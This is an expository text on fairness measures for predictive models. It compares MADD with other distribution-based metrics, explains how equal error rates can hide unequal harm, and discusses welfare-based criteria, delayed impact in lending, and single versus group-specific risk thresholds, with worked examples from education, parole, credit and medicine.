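### The same decisions from different scores

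The college's tool flags 280 of the 1,000 students in each group, using a threshold of 0.5, and makes the same errors in both. Suppose it gives every flagged student in group A a score of 0.51 and everyone else in that group 0.49, while in group B the scores are 0.99 and 0.01. The decisions and the confusion matrices stay the same. ABROCA is zero because both groups' ROC curves pass through the same single point between their ends. But the groups have no scores in common, so MADD is 0.28 + 0.72 + 0.28 + 0.72 = 2, the maximum.

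The effect of this difference depends on how the college uses the scores. If it discards them and offers every flagged student the same tutoring, students in the two groups fare equally well. If teachers see the scores, a flagged student in A will seem about as likely to pass as to fail, while one in B will seem almost certain to fail. A teacher might then decide that the student in A hardly needs help or that the student in B is beyond help, although 75% of flagged students in each group go on to fail.

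Ranking has a larger effect. If there are only 280 tutoring places for the 560 flagged students and the college fills them from the highest score down, all the places go to group B. If the college instead asked an adviser to review every borderline score, say from 0.4 to 0.6, the adviser would review everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

The college might also move the threshold. Han and colleagues point out that this is common: universities adjust their cut-offs as the number of applicants changes, and doctors may use a different cut-off for patients with a family history of a disease. Here even a small move would end the equality of error rates:

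| Threshold | A: failing students missed | A: passing students flagged | B: failing students missed | B: passing students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 30% | 10% |

Comparing error rates at a second threshold would also reveal the problem, as the table shows. So would a calibration check. In both groups, 75% of flagged students and 12.5% of the others actually fail, so A's scores are too close to the middle and B's are too extreme. If the college replaced each score with the matching failure rate, both groups would have scores of 0.75 and 0.125, and MADD would fall to 0. More generally, the bound implies that when base rates are equal, any score that satisfies equalized odds at every threshold has a MADD of 0. The example is a strong argument against checking error rates at only one threshold, but a weaker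 argument for replacing error rates with MADD.

### Base rates and errors

MADD tests the stricter version of demographic parity, so it counts real differences between groups as unfairness. If 30% of group A and 20% of group B fail, a perfect predictor that gives failing students 1 and passing students 0 has a MADD of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. This is the highest value the bound allows for scores that satisfy equalized odds, so the perfect predictor is the least fair of them by this measure.

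In a later journal article, *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness*, the team accepts this description. The article presents MADD as a measure for cases where analysts distrust the recorded target, and recommends a measure that takes outcomes into account where a difference between the groups is acceptable. It adds that a MADD of 0 means fairness only in this sense. This answers the objection but narrows the 2023 paper's claim that a lower MADD means a fairer model. Analysts have to decide whether a real difference in pass rates should count as unfair before they can use MADD to judge fairness.

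A second objection is that MADD cannot detect the case Verger and colleagues used to motivate it, a classifier that makes similar numbers of errors in two groups but harms one group much more. MADD is computed without the target, so it doesn't measure which predictions are wrong or how much harm the errors do. Suppose the two groups' histograms are identical, and the college then shuffles the scores at random among the students in B. MADD stays at 0, but the tool now catches only about 84 of B's 300 failing students instead of 210, and wrongly flags about 196 of the 700 passing students instead of 70.

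Verger and colleagues recommend using MADD alongside measures of predictive performance. Using both would expose the shuffled scores if the college measures performance separately in each group, but it would still not account for the harm each error causes.

### How much of MADD is chance

MADD adds up absolute differences, so random differences between bins never cancel out. The effect can be large. The BBB test set had roughly 670 students in one poverty group and 920 in the other. Suppose that there is no true difference between the groups and that scores are spread evenly over the 101 bins:

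1. Each bin should contain a share q = 1/101 of each group.
2. The standard deviation of the difference between the groups' shares in a bin is √(q(1 − q)(1/670 + 1/920)), or about 0.0050.
3. The average size of a normally distributed difference is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. That makes 0.0040 per bin.
4. Over 101 bins, this adds up to about 0.4.

MADD would thus be about 0.4 even for a model that treats both groups exactly alike. For disability, where the smaller group had only about 140 students in the test set, the same calculation gives 0.7. It gives less than 0.06 for a model that produces only three scores, each equally often, as a simple decision tree might. Chance can't explain a MADD of 1.85, but it makes comparisons between models and between features less reliable. Part of the gap between logistic regression and the decision tree could come from the number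 of different scores each one produces. Shuffling the group labels and recomputing MADD, as Dang and colleagues did for ABROCA, would show how large that part is.

*A Comprehensive Study* deals with a related problem, the choice of bin width. Narrow bins let in more noise, while wide ones conceal real differences, and with a single bin MADD is always 0. The article proves that if the underlying distributions are smooth enough, the error is smallest when the bin width is of the order of

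(1/√n_A + 1/√n_B)^(2/3)

where n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups. For the BBB poverty groups this is about 0.17. Since the formula gives only an order of magnitude, the team wrote an algorithm that computes MADD for many widths and selects the range in which it varies least. In a simulation with 10,000 people per group, the algorithm chose widths from 0.007 to 0.040 and arrived at a MADD of 1.19. With well-chosen widths, the average error was 0.08 for a total of about 400 people and 0.028 for about 3,000.

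Those errors are small, but the simulated groups had very different scores. Chance inflates MADD most when the groups are alike, because every random difference then adds to the total. Using 20 bins instead of 101 lowers the result of the BBB poverty calculation from 0.4 to 0.18, but not to zero. A value can therefore be stable across bin widths and still be considerably inflated by chance.

The team also recomputed the Open University results with the new widths. In BBB, 7 of the 12 values stayed the same and the others moved by 0.026 on average. In FFF, 6 stayed the same and the others moved by 0.07. Most of the unchanged values came from nearest neighbours and the decision tree, which give so few different scores that bin width hardly matters. The choice of bin width therefore did not cause the original results, and poverty still had the highest average MADD in BBB.

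### Bringing the groups' scores together

The same article uses MADD to correct a model's scores after training. It moves each group's distribution towards the distribution for all students, f:

new f_A = (1 − λ)·f_A + λ·f

and likewise for B. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 both groups have the same distribution. Students keep their rank within their own group and receive whatever score belongs to that rank in the new distribution. In large samples, this reduces MADD to about 1 − λ times its old value. To choose λ, the team minimized the average of the error rate and half of MADD, which gives the two equal weight.

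For poverty in BBB, half of MADD fell from 0.431 to 0.158 at its lowest, a cut of 63%, while the error rate rose only from 0.332 to 0.336. However, the model had little accuracy to lose, since always predicting the more common outcome would have given an error rate of about 0.30. The result also came from a validation set of about 700 students, too few to locate the best λ precisely. In a simulation with 10,000 people per group, the error rate rose more, from 0.361 to 0.390, as half of MADD fell from 0.598 to 0.063. The method also requires data on each student's group, and it can give different new scores to two students with the same original score.

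A simpler approach is to stop using the sensitive feature as an input. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, tested this for disability in course BBB. They compared a model that used disability, one that did not, and a "counterfactual" model that also left out previous education, because disability affected previous education in their estimated causal graph.

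| Course BBB, disability | MADD | ABROCA |
|---|---|---|
| Disability as an input | 0.59 | 0.102 |
| Disability left out | 0.32 | 0.022 |
| Disability and previous education left out | 0.28 | 0.018 |

Leaving out disability nearly halved MADD and lowered the AUC by no more than 0.01 in any of the four types of classifier tested. Leaving out previous education as well lowered the AUC by 0.03 to 0.07 in total and hardly changed MADD. Since so few BBB students had declared a disability, chance may account for much of the remaining MADD of 0.28. ABROCA fell along with MADD here, so the two measures do not always disagree. The results also suggest that some of the high values in the 2023 experiment came from giving the models the sensitive features.

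### Other ways to compare scores

In January 2023, four months before the MADD paper appeared, Han and colleagues proposed the area between the two groups' probability density curves (ABPC). ABPC is the same quantity as MADD, computed from smooth curves instead of bins, and it also ranges from 0 to 2.

Their experiments show why comparing average scores is not enough. They trained a neural network to predict income from American census records, then retrained it with a penalty on the gap between men's and women's average scores. The penalty cut that gap from 26 percentage points to 1.3, but the distributions remained far apart, with ABPC falling only from 0.99 to 0.81.

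Han and colleagues proposed a second measure, the area between the cumulative curves (ABCC). Each curve shows the share of one group with a score up to any given value. ABCC runs from 0 to 1 and equals the gap in flag rates averaged over all possible thresholds. It also equals the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. MADD measures how many people's scores would have to change, but not by how much.

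Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, object that an average over all thresholds can hide a large gap at the threshold an institution uses, so they measure the largest gap in flag rates at any threshold. On the census data, an existing fairness method had an ABCC of 0.066 and a largest gap of 24 points, while their own method had a slightly worse ABCC of 0.072 but a largest gap of 14 points. They designed their method to reduce the largest gap, so its better result on that measure is expected, but the example shows that the two measures can rank models differently.

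A gap that exists only in a tiny range of thresholds may not matter in practice. Jin and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, ε. For each threshold they take the smallest gap found within ε of it, and then report the largest of these values. The college example shows what difference this makes. Group A's scores are again 0.49 and 0.51, but now compare two versions of group B:

| Measure | B's scores are 0.01 and 0.99 | B's scores are 0.48 and 0.52 |
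|---|---|---|
| MADD, with bins of 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| ABCC | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Largest gap in flag rates | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Largest gap with ε = 0.01 | 0.72 | 0 |

In the second version, hardly anyone would notice the difference between the groups' scores, yet MADD is still at its maximum. Han and colleagues consider this insensitivity to the size of the difference an advantage of ABPC, because a change of scale that preserves all the information in the scores should not change how fair a model looks. Their argument makes sense if only the ranking of students matters. If teachers read the scores as probabilities, the distance between 0.51 and 0.99 matters a great deal, and ABCC is the better measure. For a college that expects to move its threshold, the largest gap is more useful, because it shows how unequal the flag rates could become.

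ABCC is also much less sensitive to chance. For groups of 670 and 920 with evenly spread scores and no true difference, it would be about 0.016 on its scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.4 for MADD on its scale from 0 to 2. ABCC doesn't use bins, so analysts don't have to choose a bin width.

All these measures test demographic parity, so they share MADD's problem with base rates. An auditor who trusts the target can avoid this problem by computing any of the measures separately for students who fail and students who pass. That tests equalized odds across the whole range of scores instead of at a single threshold.

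## When equal numbers of errors do unequal harm

MADD and similar measures compare the scores a model gives, but the harm comes from what an institution does with those scores. Two groups can have the same number of errors and suffer unequally because the errors differ in kind, because the same error harms one group more, or because the institution acts differently on the same prediction.

### Different kinds of error

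Suppose again that 300 of the 1,000 students in each group fail, and that the college's tool misclassifies 160 students in each group. Its false positives are false alarms, and its false negatives are misses.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 70 | 150 |
| Misses | 90 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |

If flagged students have to leave the course, group B has more than twice as many wrongful removals as group A. If flagged students get tutoring, group A is harmed more, because 90 of its failing students go without help. Accuracy parity holds in both cases. Comparing false positives and false negatives separately would reveal the difference. The false positive rate is 10% for group A and 21% for group B, while the false negative rate is 30% for group A and 3% for group B.

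Berk and colleagues define a test for the mix of errors, which they call treatment equality. It requires the ratio of misses to false alarms to be the same in every group. Here the ratio is 1.3 in A and 0.07 in B. Treatment equality can fail even when both error rates are equal, as in their hypothetical example of a tool that predicts who will fail on parole:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Fail on parole | 500 | 1,000 |
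| Succeed on parole | 500 | 500 |
| Misses | 200 | 400 |
| False alarms | 200 | 200 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 40% |
| Misses per false alarm | 1 | 2 |

The ratio depends on the base rate, p, as well as on the error rates:

misses / false alarms = p/(1 − p) × FNR/FPR

Berk and colleagues interpret the ratio as the relative weight a tool gives each kind of error. A tool that makes two misses for every false alarm behaves as if a false alarm were twice as bad as a miss, so different ratios mean that it weighs errors differently for men and women. But the two columns differ only in how many people fail, so the ratio is weak evidence of how bad anyone believes a false alarm is. Retuning the tool to make 200 misses among men restores a ratio of 1, but it also cuts the men's false negative rate to 20%, half the women's. Treatment equality also ignores the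 total number of errors, so two groups of the same size satisfy it even if one has 9 misses and 7 false alarms and the other has 90 and 70.

### Different costs for the same error

Now go back to the original tool, which makes 70 false alarms and 90 misses in each group. Suppose a flag obliges students to attend weekend classes. Most students in B have weekend jobs and lose wages, while most students in A do not. Let a false alarm cost 1 in A and 4 in B, and let a miss cost 2 in both:

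- Group A: 70 × 1 + 90 × 2 = 250
- Group B: 70 × 4 + 90 × 2 = 460

Group B bears 84% more harm, although both error rates, precision, accuracy and the ratio of misses to false alarms are all equal.

*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) lists a criterion called cost ratio parity, under which the relative cost of the two errors should be the same for every group. This criterion would rule out the costs above, but it would allow costs of 2 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss in B. Those are double the costs in A, and B's total harm would then be 500.

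Unequal costs also affect where the college should put its threshold. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging a student who has a probability q of failing does less expected harm than not flagging when

q > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

That is 0.33 in group A and 0.67 in group B. A college trying to minimize harm would use two thresholds, which would generally give the groups different error rates.

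### Different uses of the same prediction

So far only errors have done harm. If the college offers flagged students in group A tutoring but moves those in group B to a lower track, its correct flags matter as well. The table measures harm against doing nothing, so a negative number is a benefit:

| | Students in each group | Harm to each in A (tutoring) | Harm to each in B (lower track) |
|---|---|---|---|
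| Flagged, would fail | 210 | −2 | 1 |
| Flagged, would pass | 70 | 1 | 4 |
| Not flagged | 720 | 0 | 0 |
| Total harm | | −350 | 490 |

The harms in A are the same as in the weekend example, but counted from a different starting point. In B, a miss now benefits the student. Most of the gap of 840 between the groups comes from the 210 students the tool classified correctly, whom error counts exclude.

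Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, describe three cases in which the same kind of prediction has different value. Every reasonably qualified job applicant gains from an interview. A loan helps a borrower who can repay it but hurts one who will default. Preventive treatment with severe side effects helps people who would otherwise develop the disease but harms everyone else who receives it. They conclude that a fairness test has to consider how much an outcome helps or harms the person, as well as that person's moral claim to it.

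### What error rates fix and what they leave free

The three cases are all instances of one formula. The expected harm per person in group g is

H_g = p_g × [(1 − FNR_g) × c_TP,g + FNR_g × c_FN,g] + (1 − p_g) × [FPR_g × c_FP,g + (1 − FPR_g) × c_TN,g]

Here each c is the average harm, within the group, from a true positive (TP), false negative (FN), false positive (FP) or true negative (TN). Equalized odds makes FNR and FPR the same in every group, but the base rate and all four average harms can still differ between groups. Accuracy parity constrains even less, because it equalizes only the combined rate of the two kinds of error.

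In the weekend example, the groups differ only in how much harm a false alarm does, so the gap in harm is 0.7 × 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.21 per student, or 210 per 1,000 students. Different base rates can also create a gap, even if each type of error does the same harm in both groups. Suppose that in the parole example only false alarms hurt the parolee, and each does 1 unit of harm. The average harm is 0.20 per woman and 0.13 per man, because a larger share of the women would have succeeded and so could suffer a false alarm.

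### Comparing welfare directly

If harm is what matters, an auditor could compare harm instead of errors. Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, build a general test of this kind. They assign a utility to each of the four combinations of decision and outcome, and then compare the groups' expected utility, E(U). They also let the auditor restrict the comparison to people with the same moral claim, J. For a loan, for instance, the auditor might decide that only people who would repay have a claim. Their egalitarian criterion is

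E(U | J = j, group A) = E(U | J = j, group B)

They prove that this is equivalent to equalized odds if J is the true outcome, the decision makes a difference to people with either outcome, and the utilities do not depend on the group. Equal error rates therefore guarantee equal welfare among people with the same outcome, but only when the stakes are the same for both groups, which is not true in the case of the students who lose wages.

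Equality is only one of the patterns of justice they consider. The others are:

- Maximin: make the expected utility of the worst-off group as high as possible.
- Prioritarianism: maximize k × E(U) for the worst-off group plus E(U) for the better-off group, with k greater than 1.
- Sufficientarianism: make sure that every group's expected utility reaches a minimum, t.

A hypothetical cancer drug shows why the utilities matter. Baumann and colleagues measure a patient's loss in years of healthy life. An untreated patient loses 0.4, a treated patient without side effects loses nothing, and a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8. Treatment therefore reduces expected loss only for patients with more than a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. In the example, patients from a minority group have lower chances, partly because the clinical trials included few people like them, so fewer of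 them get the drug. Treating equal shares of both groups would mean giving the drug to minority patients with, say, a 40% chance, whose expected loss would rise from 0.4 to 0.48. Any rule that lowers the minority's threshold below 50%, including one meant to equalize true positive rates, also raises the expected loss of the patients it adds.

Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, start from individuals instead of groups. They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose between societies without knowing which position in them they will occupy. A fair model, in their view, is the one that a cautious person would choose without knowing which of its subjects they would be. If b_i is the benefit that person i gets from a model, its score is

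(1/n) × Σ b_i^α, with 0 < α < 1

The exponent α makes an extra unit of benefit count for more when it goes to someone who has little. In the paper's example, one model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8. A second gives them 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2, which has the same average, and a third gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. With α = 0.5, the models score 0.894, 0.884 and 0.996. The equal model scores higher than the second, but the third scores highest, even though it is unequal and gives one person slightly less than the equal model does.

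Developers can use the score as a constraint by training the most accurate model that reaches a minimum score. Heidari and colleagues did this with the COMPAS data, setting the benefit at 0 for a wrong unfavourable prediction, 1 for a correct prediction and 1.5 for a wrong favourable one. As they raised the minimum, the gaps in error rates between racial groups shrank to zero. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the score is highest when everyone gets the favourable prediction, and giving everyone the same prediction removes the gaps. The measure therefore has to be limited by something else, such as accuracy or the number of places available.

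Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, reverse the problem. They suppose that a social planner with a limited budget hands out the favourable predictions so as to maximize Σ w_i × u_i, where u_i is a person's utility and w_i is the weight society puts on it. They then work out which weights would make an existing classifier's decisions the best choice:

w_i = k / m_i

Here m_i is what person i gains from a favourable prediction, and k is a constant set by the budget. If one person gains 1 and another gains 4, the first has four times the weight. For yes-or-no decisions, a range of weights would justify the same choices, so the formula gives only one of the possible sets. Even so, people can judge a classifier by asking whether they would defend the priorities these weights imply.

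Hu and Chen also tested how a group's welfare, measured as the share of its members with a favourable prediction, changes as a fairness constraint gets stricter. They proved that someone who always prefers the "fairer" of two classifiers will sometimes choose one that is worse for both groups and for the institution, and they found examples in American census data on income. Their constraint, a convenient substitute for the usual tests, limits how strongly group membership varies with distance from the decision boundary, so the examples do not show how often equalized odds itself would have this effect. Their measure of welfare also counts every favourable prediction as equally good, which the cancer drug example gives reason to doubt.

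### Who sets the costs

All these proposals require numerical values for costs or benefits, which their creators chose themselves. An institution could likewise choose costs that make its own system look fair. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that defining utility is difficult in practice, and they offer no general procedure for it.

Leaving out the harm each error does doesn't avoid the problem, because equal error rates measure welfare only if the stakes are equal. According to the 2020 paper on conformal prediction sets, stakeholders in risk assessment choose the relative weight of the two errors as a matter of policy. The algorithm incorporates their choice, which often changes the predicted risks dramatically. Students or defendants can at least dispute a weight that has been published.

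Rough estimates of harm may also be good enough. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) studies what happens when a regulator makes a lender equalize welfare across groups but measures welfare wrongly. If the regulator's measure identifies the truly disadvantaged group, the rule never lowers that group's true welfare. If it identifies the wrong group, the rule never raises the disadvantaged group's true welfare and may lower it. So identifying the right group matters more than measuring welfare exactly. In the weekend example, B is worse off whenever a false alarm harms its students more than it harms students in A, provided that a miss harms students in both groups equally. If the harm from a false alarm in B were only 2, B would still be worse off unless the harm from a miss in B were less than about 1.2. An auditor can report such ranges instead of defending one number.

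A deeper objection is that nobody can compare one person's harm with another's. Lost wages and a lost chance to take advanced mathematics have no common unit, and people may value the same loss differently. Heidari and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone's benefits can be measured on one scale and that everyone has the same attitude to risk. Hu and Chen reply that governments make such comparisons whenever they design taxes or social programmes, and can justify making them. That defence is weaker for a private lender. Where the harm has a natural unit, such as days in jail or money lost, an auditor can compare amounts without claiming to know how each person feels about them. Even then, losing a day's wages may matter more to someone with no savings.

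### Equality or priority for the worst off

Even with agreed costs, people can disagree about which distribution is best. Suppose the college can choose between four policies with the following total harm:

| Policy | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 250 | 460 |
| Equal | 440 | 440 |
| Cautious | 260 | 430 |
| Efficient | 150 | 440 |

An egalitarian would choose the equal policy, even though it harms A far more than the efficient policy does and leaves B no better off. Someone who follows maximin would choose the cautious policy, because it keeps the worst-off group's harm to 430, the lowest possible. A prioritarian who counts harm to the worse-off group double would prefer the efficient policy, and would switch to the cautious one only if that harm counted more than 11 times as much. A sufficientarian who sets the harm limit at 450 would reject only the current policy.

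In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) simulated lending with American credit scores under two fairness rules. The first minimizes the gap between two groups' losses, and the second minimizes the loss of the worse-off group. Both rules lowered the credit score required of Black applicants. The second left the requirement for white applicants nearly unchanged at about 600, while the first raised it to 700 once fairness had a weight of around 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first rule therefore achieved part of its equality by refusing loans to white applicants who would otherwise have got them, which philosophers call levelling down.

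### Harm that arrives later

The cost of a decision may also appear only after some time. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank whose loans change borrowers' credit scores. If a borrower with score x repays with probability ρ(x), the expected change in score is

Δ(x) = c₊ × ρ(x) + c₋ × (1 − ρ(x))

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the penalty for defaulting. Adding up Δ(x) over everyone in a group who gets a loan, and dividing by the size of the group, gives the change in the group's average score. Liu and colleagues call a policy actively harmful to a group if that average falls.

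Suppose a repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and a default takes away 150. The borrower gains on average only if the chance of repayment is above 150/225, or 67%. If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, it breaks even at 5/6, or 83%. Lending to people between 67% and 83% therefore costs the bank money on average but raises their scores. At 75%, the expected gain is about 19 points. At 60%, the expected loss is 15 points. A fairness rule that makes the bank lower its threshold for a group can therefore help that group, but can harm it if the threshold drops too far.

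Liu and colleagues proved that both demographic parity and equal true positive rates can make the disadvantaged group's average score rise, stay the same or fall. In some settings, only demographic parity makes it fall. Under a mild assumption, a bank that maximizes profit without a fairness rule never lowers the group's average score, although it may miss large improvements. Fairness rules do better if the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, because it then refuses some good loans.

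The model covers a single round of lending and treats the credit score as a measure of well-being. It also assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average, so it does not count what someone loses by being unable to buy a car or take a course. Liu and colleagues note that the model can include such a loss. They did not test full equalized odds, but their result shows that equal true positive rates, which are half of it, do not protect a group from harm.

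Valdrighi and colleagues extended the model to ask whether a fairer policy could also end up better for the lender. They simulated 500,000 applicants, of whom 88% were white and 12% Black, and let a refusal lower an applicant's score by 50 points. The lender lost money on defaults and earned it on repaid loans. They gave priority to the worse-off group, and varied how much a repayment raised a borrower's score while keeping the penalty for default at 150:

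| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weight below which a fairer policy is at least as good for everyone | Required score for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the required score was about 655. Lending to people just below that score cost the lender a little at first, but those who repaid came back as better customers. This benefit disappeared under the rule that minimizes the gap between groups, because the lender lost more by turning away white applicants. The results depend on changes in score that Valdrighi and colleagues assumed rather than measured.

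In another of their simulations, a lender's accuracy, which might be taken as a sign of fair treatment, improved because its policy harmed applicants. They let scores fall after a default but never rise, and judged the lender by its accuracy. As the lender accepted more Black applicants who were likely to default, their average chance of repaying a future loan fell. The lender's accuracy rose because people who had defaulted now had low scores, so it could correctly reject them.

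### Error rates after the tool is in use

The same thing can happen at the college. Suppose the tool has equal error rates when the college first tests it. The college then gives flagged students in A tutoring, which lets half of those who would have failed pass. It moves flagged students in B to a lower track, which causes half of those who would have passed to fail. An audit a year later would find the following:

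| | Before use, both groups | A after tutoring | B after the lower track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and failed | 210 | 105 | 245 |
| Flagged and passed | 70 | 175 | 35 |
| Not flagged and failed | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Not flagged and passed | 630 | 630 | 630 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 46% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 22% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 74% | 88% |

The tool now looks worse on every measure for the group it helped and better for the group it harmed, so an auditor who tried to restore equal error rates would be correcting the wrong problem.

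Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) show in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that this kind of shift is general. An error rate compares predictions with outcomes, and a tool that changes decisions also changes outcomes. A predictor can therefore satisfy equalized odds in the training data but violate it once deployed, even if the same people apply and nothing else changes. Demographic parity still holds in that case because it does not depend on outcomes.

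In one simulated example, a loan multiplies an applicant's odds of becoming a homeowner by ten. The predictor uses a feature unrelated to home ownership, so at first its error rates are equal for men and women, with a false positive rate of 31%. Loan officers then favor one sex when approving applicants with positive predictions. If they approved every applicant of that sex with a positive prediction, that group's false positive rate would fall to about 14%, while the other group's stayed at 31%.

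Mishler and Dalmasso recommend comparing predictions with what would have happened without the intervention. For the college, that would restore the original error rates in both groups. But the college can't observe how a tutored student would have done without tutoring, and estimating it requires assumptions about why some students got help and others did not. This approach also corrects only the measurement of errors, so it would show equal error rates in A and B even though being flagged helped one group and harmed the other.

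Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gives schools a risk rating for each pupil. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly a decade of data to study whether these ratings help pupils graduate. They compared pupils just above and just below the cut-offs between ratings. These pupils are otherwise very similar, so a difference in their graduation rates is evidence of the rating's effect. The system ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the analysis could not rule out that it had no benefit. The researchers also argue that schools could direct help just as efficiently by using information about pupils' schools and districts, without individual scores.

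Running the same comparison separately for each group would show whether a warning helps one group more than another, at least for pupils near a cut-off. The resulting estimates would replace some of the assumed values in the harm formula, but detecting effects this small would require many pupils in each group.

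## Equal error rates reached by holding groups to different standards

In the college example, one threshold gave both groups equal error rates because each had the same mix of high-risk and low-risk students. Most real groups have different mixes, so an institution that applies one threshold to accurate risk estimates will usually have unequal error rates. With the information it has, it can equalize them only by holding the groups to different standards or by deliberately making worse decisions about one of them.

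### Why one standard gives unequal error rates

Suppose that a tool estimates risk accurately, so that 10% of the people it rates at 10% have the outcome. Group A has 600 people at 10% risk and 400 at 60%. Group B has 600 at 10% and 400 at 80%. If the institution flags everyone with a risk of at least 50%, it flags 400 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 38% |
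| Flagged, would have the outcome | 240 | 320 |
| Flagged, would not | 160 | 80 |
| Not flagged, would have the outcome | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged, would not | 540 | 540 |
| False positive rate | 22.9% | 12.9% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 15.8% |

Two people at the same risk always get the same decision. But among people who would not have the outcome, those in A are nearly twice as likely to be flagged as those in B. The flags in A go to people at 60% risk, so 40% of those flags are wrong, compared with 20% in B.

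Economists call this problem infra-marginality. An institution holds groups to the same standard if it treats them the same at the margin, which here is the 50% threshold. Error rates also depend on how far people lie above or below the margin, so they can differ between groups held to the same standard.

To raise B's false positive rate to 22.9%, the institution needs about 62 more false positives there. It already flags everyone in B at 80% risk, so it has to start flagging people at 10% risk. One in ten of them would have the outcome, so it has to flag about 69 people to get 62 false positives, while flagging nobody at the same risk in A. It could instead lower A's rate to 12.9% by no longer flagging about 174 of the 400 people at 60% risk, but it would then miss 55% of the people in A who have the outcome, up from 20%.

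Holding groups to the same standard here means applying the same risk threshold to each, but the same score can reflect different risks in different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from Broward County, Florida, where women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with that score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a seven were about as risky as men with a five. A judge who detained everyone with a seven or more would therefore hold women to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel would let the model use gender to correct the risk estimates, then apply one risk threshold to everyone.

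### The case for a single risk threshold

In the argument for a single threshold, as with the bank and the college, the best threshold depends on how much good and harm each decision does. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining a defendant does harm, for instance, the threshold is a 50% chance that the defendant will commit a crime. As long as this ratio is the same for everyone, so is the best threshold. Any other rule detains some people whose detention does more harm than good, or releases some whose detention would do more good than harm.

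Corbett-Davies and Goel use the term "classification parity" for any test that equalizes a measure taken from the confusion matrix, and they object to the whole family. They illustrate the cost with the Broward County data, in which 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. They assume a threshold of 25%, meaning that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. Equal false positive rates would then require a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but it describes the white threshold as the stricter one, which only this order fits.)

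White defendants with risks between 17% and 25% would go to jail needlessly. Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31% would go free, and if most violence happens between people who know each other, the resulting crimes would mainly harm Black communities. Both groups would therefore be worse off, but this conclusion depends on the risk estimates, which would be wrong if arrests were a biased record of crime.

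A group's false positive rate can also fall while its treatment gets worse. Suppose prosecutors start charging many Black people with minor drug offences, and courts release them before trial because they pose little risk of violence. The number of wrongly detained Black defendants stays the same, but the total number who would not reoffend grows, so the rate falls. Corbett-Davies and Goel use this example to show that the rate is a poor guide to a group's well-being.

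Medicine offers a cleaner test than bail, because the same patient bears the costs of a needless test and of a missed disease. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, estimated the risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, using survey data on 18,000 American adults. Earlier research suggested that screening benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. The researchers compared that single threshold with a pair of thresholds that equalizes the share of diabetic patients whom screening misses:

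| | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Share of diabetic patients missed | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| Thresholds for equal miss rates | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Share of diabetic patients missed | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Under the second policy, white patients with risks between 0.9% and 1.5% take a test whose downsides outweigh its benefits for them, while Asian patients with risks between 1.5% and 2.5% miss a test that would probably benefit them. Closing a gap of less than two percentage points requires a threshold for Asian patients that is almost three times the threshold for white patients.

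Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) analyze decisions with several goals in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, an expanded version of the 2018 paper. They imagine a college that wants its students to be both well prepared and diverse, and they consider a family of views about how much each goal matters. They prove that common fairness tests almost always lead to a "strongly Pareto dominated" policy, meaning that another feasible policy is better according to every view in the family. In their example, a college that satisfies the tests ends up with a class that is both less diverse and less prepared than it could have had. They use causal versions of the tests because admission itself affects whether a student graduates.

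Group-specific thresholds can still be justified. In the weekend-class example, a false alarm did more harm in one group than in the other, which was a reason to use two thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept such reasons, but they object to setting different thresholds only to equalize error rates, regardless of how much harm the errors do in each group.

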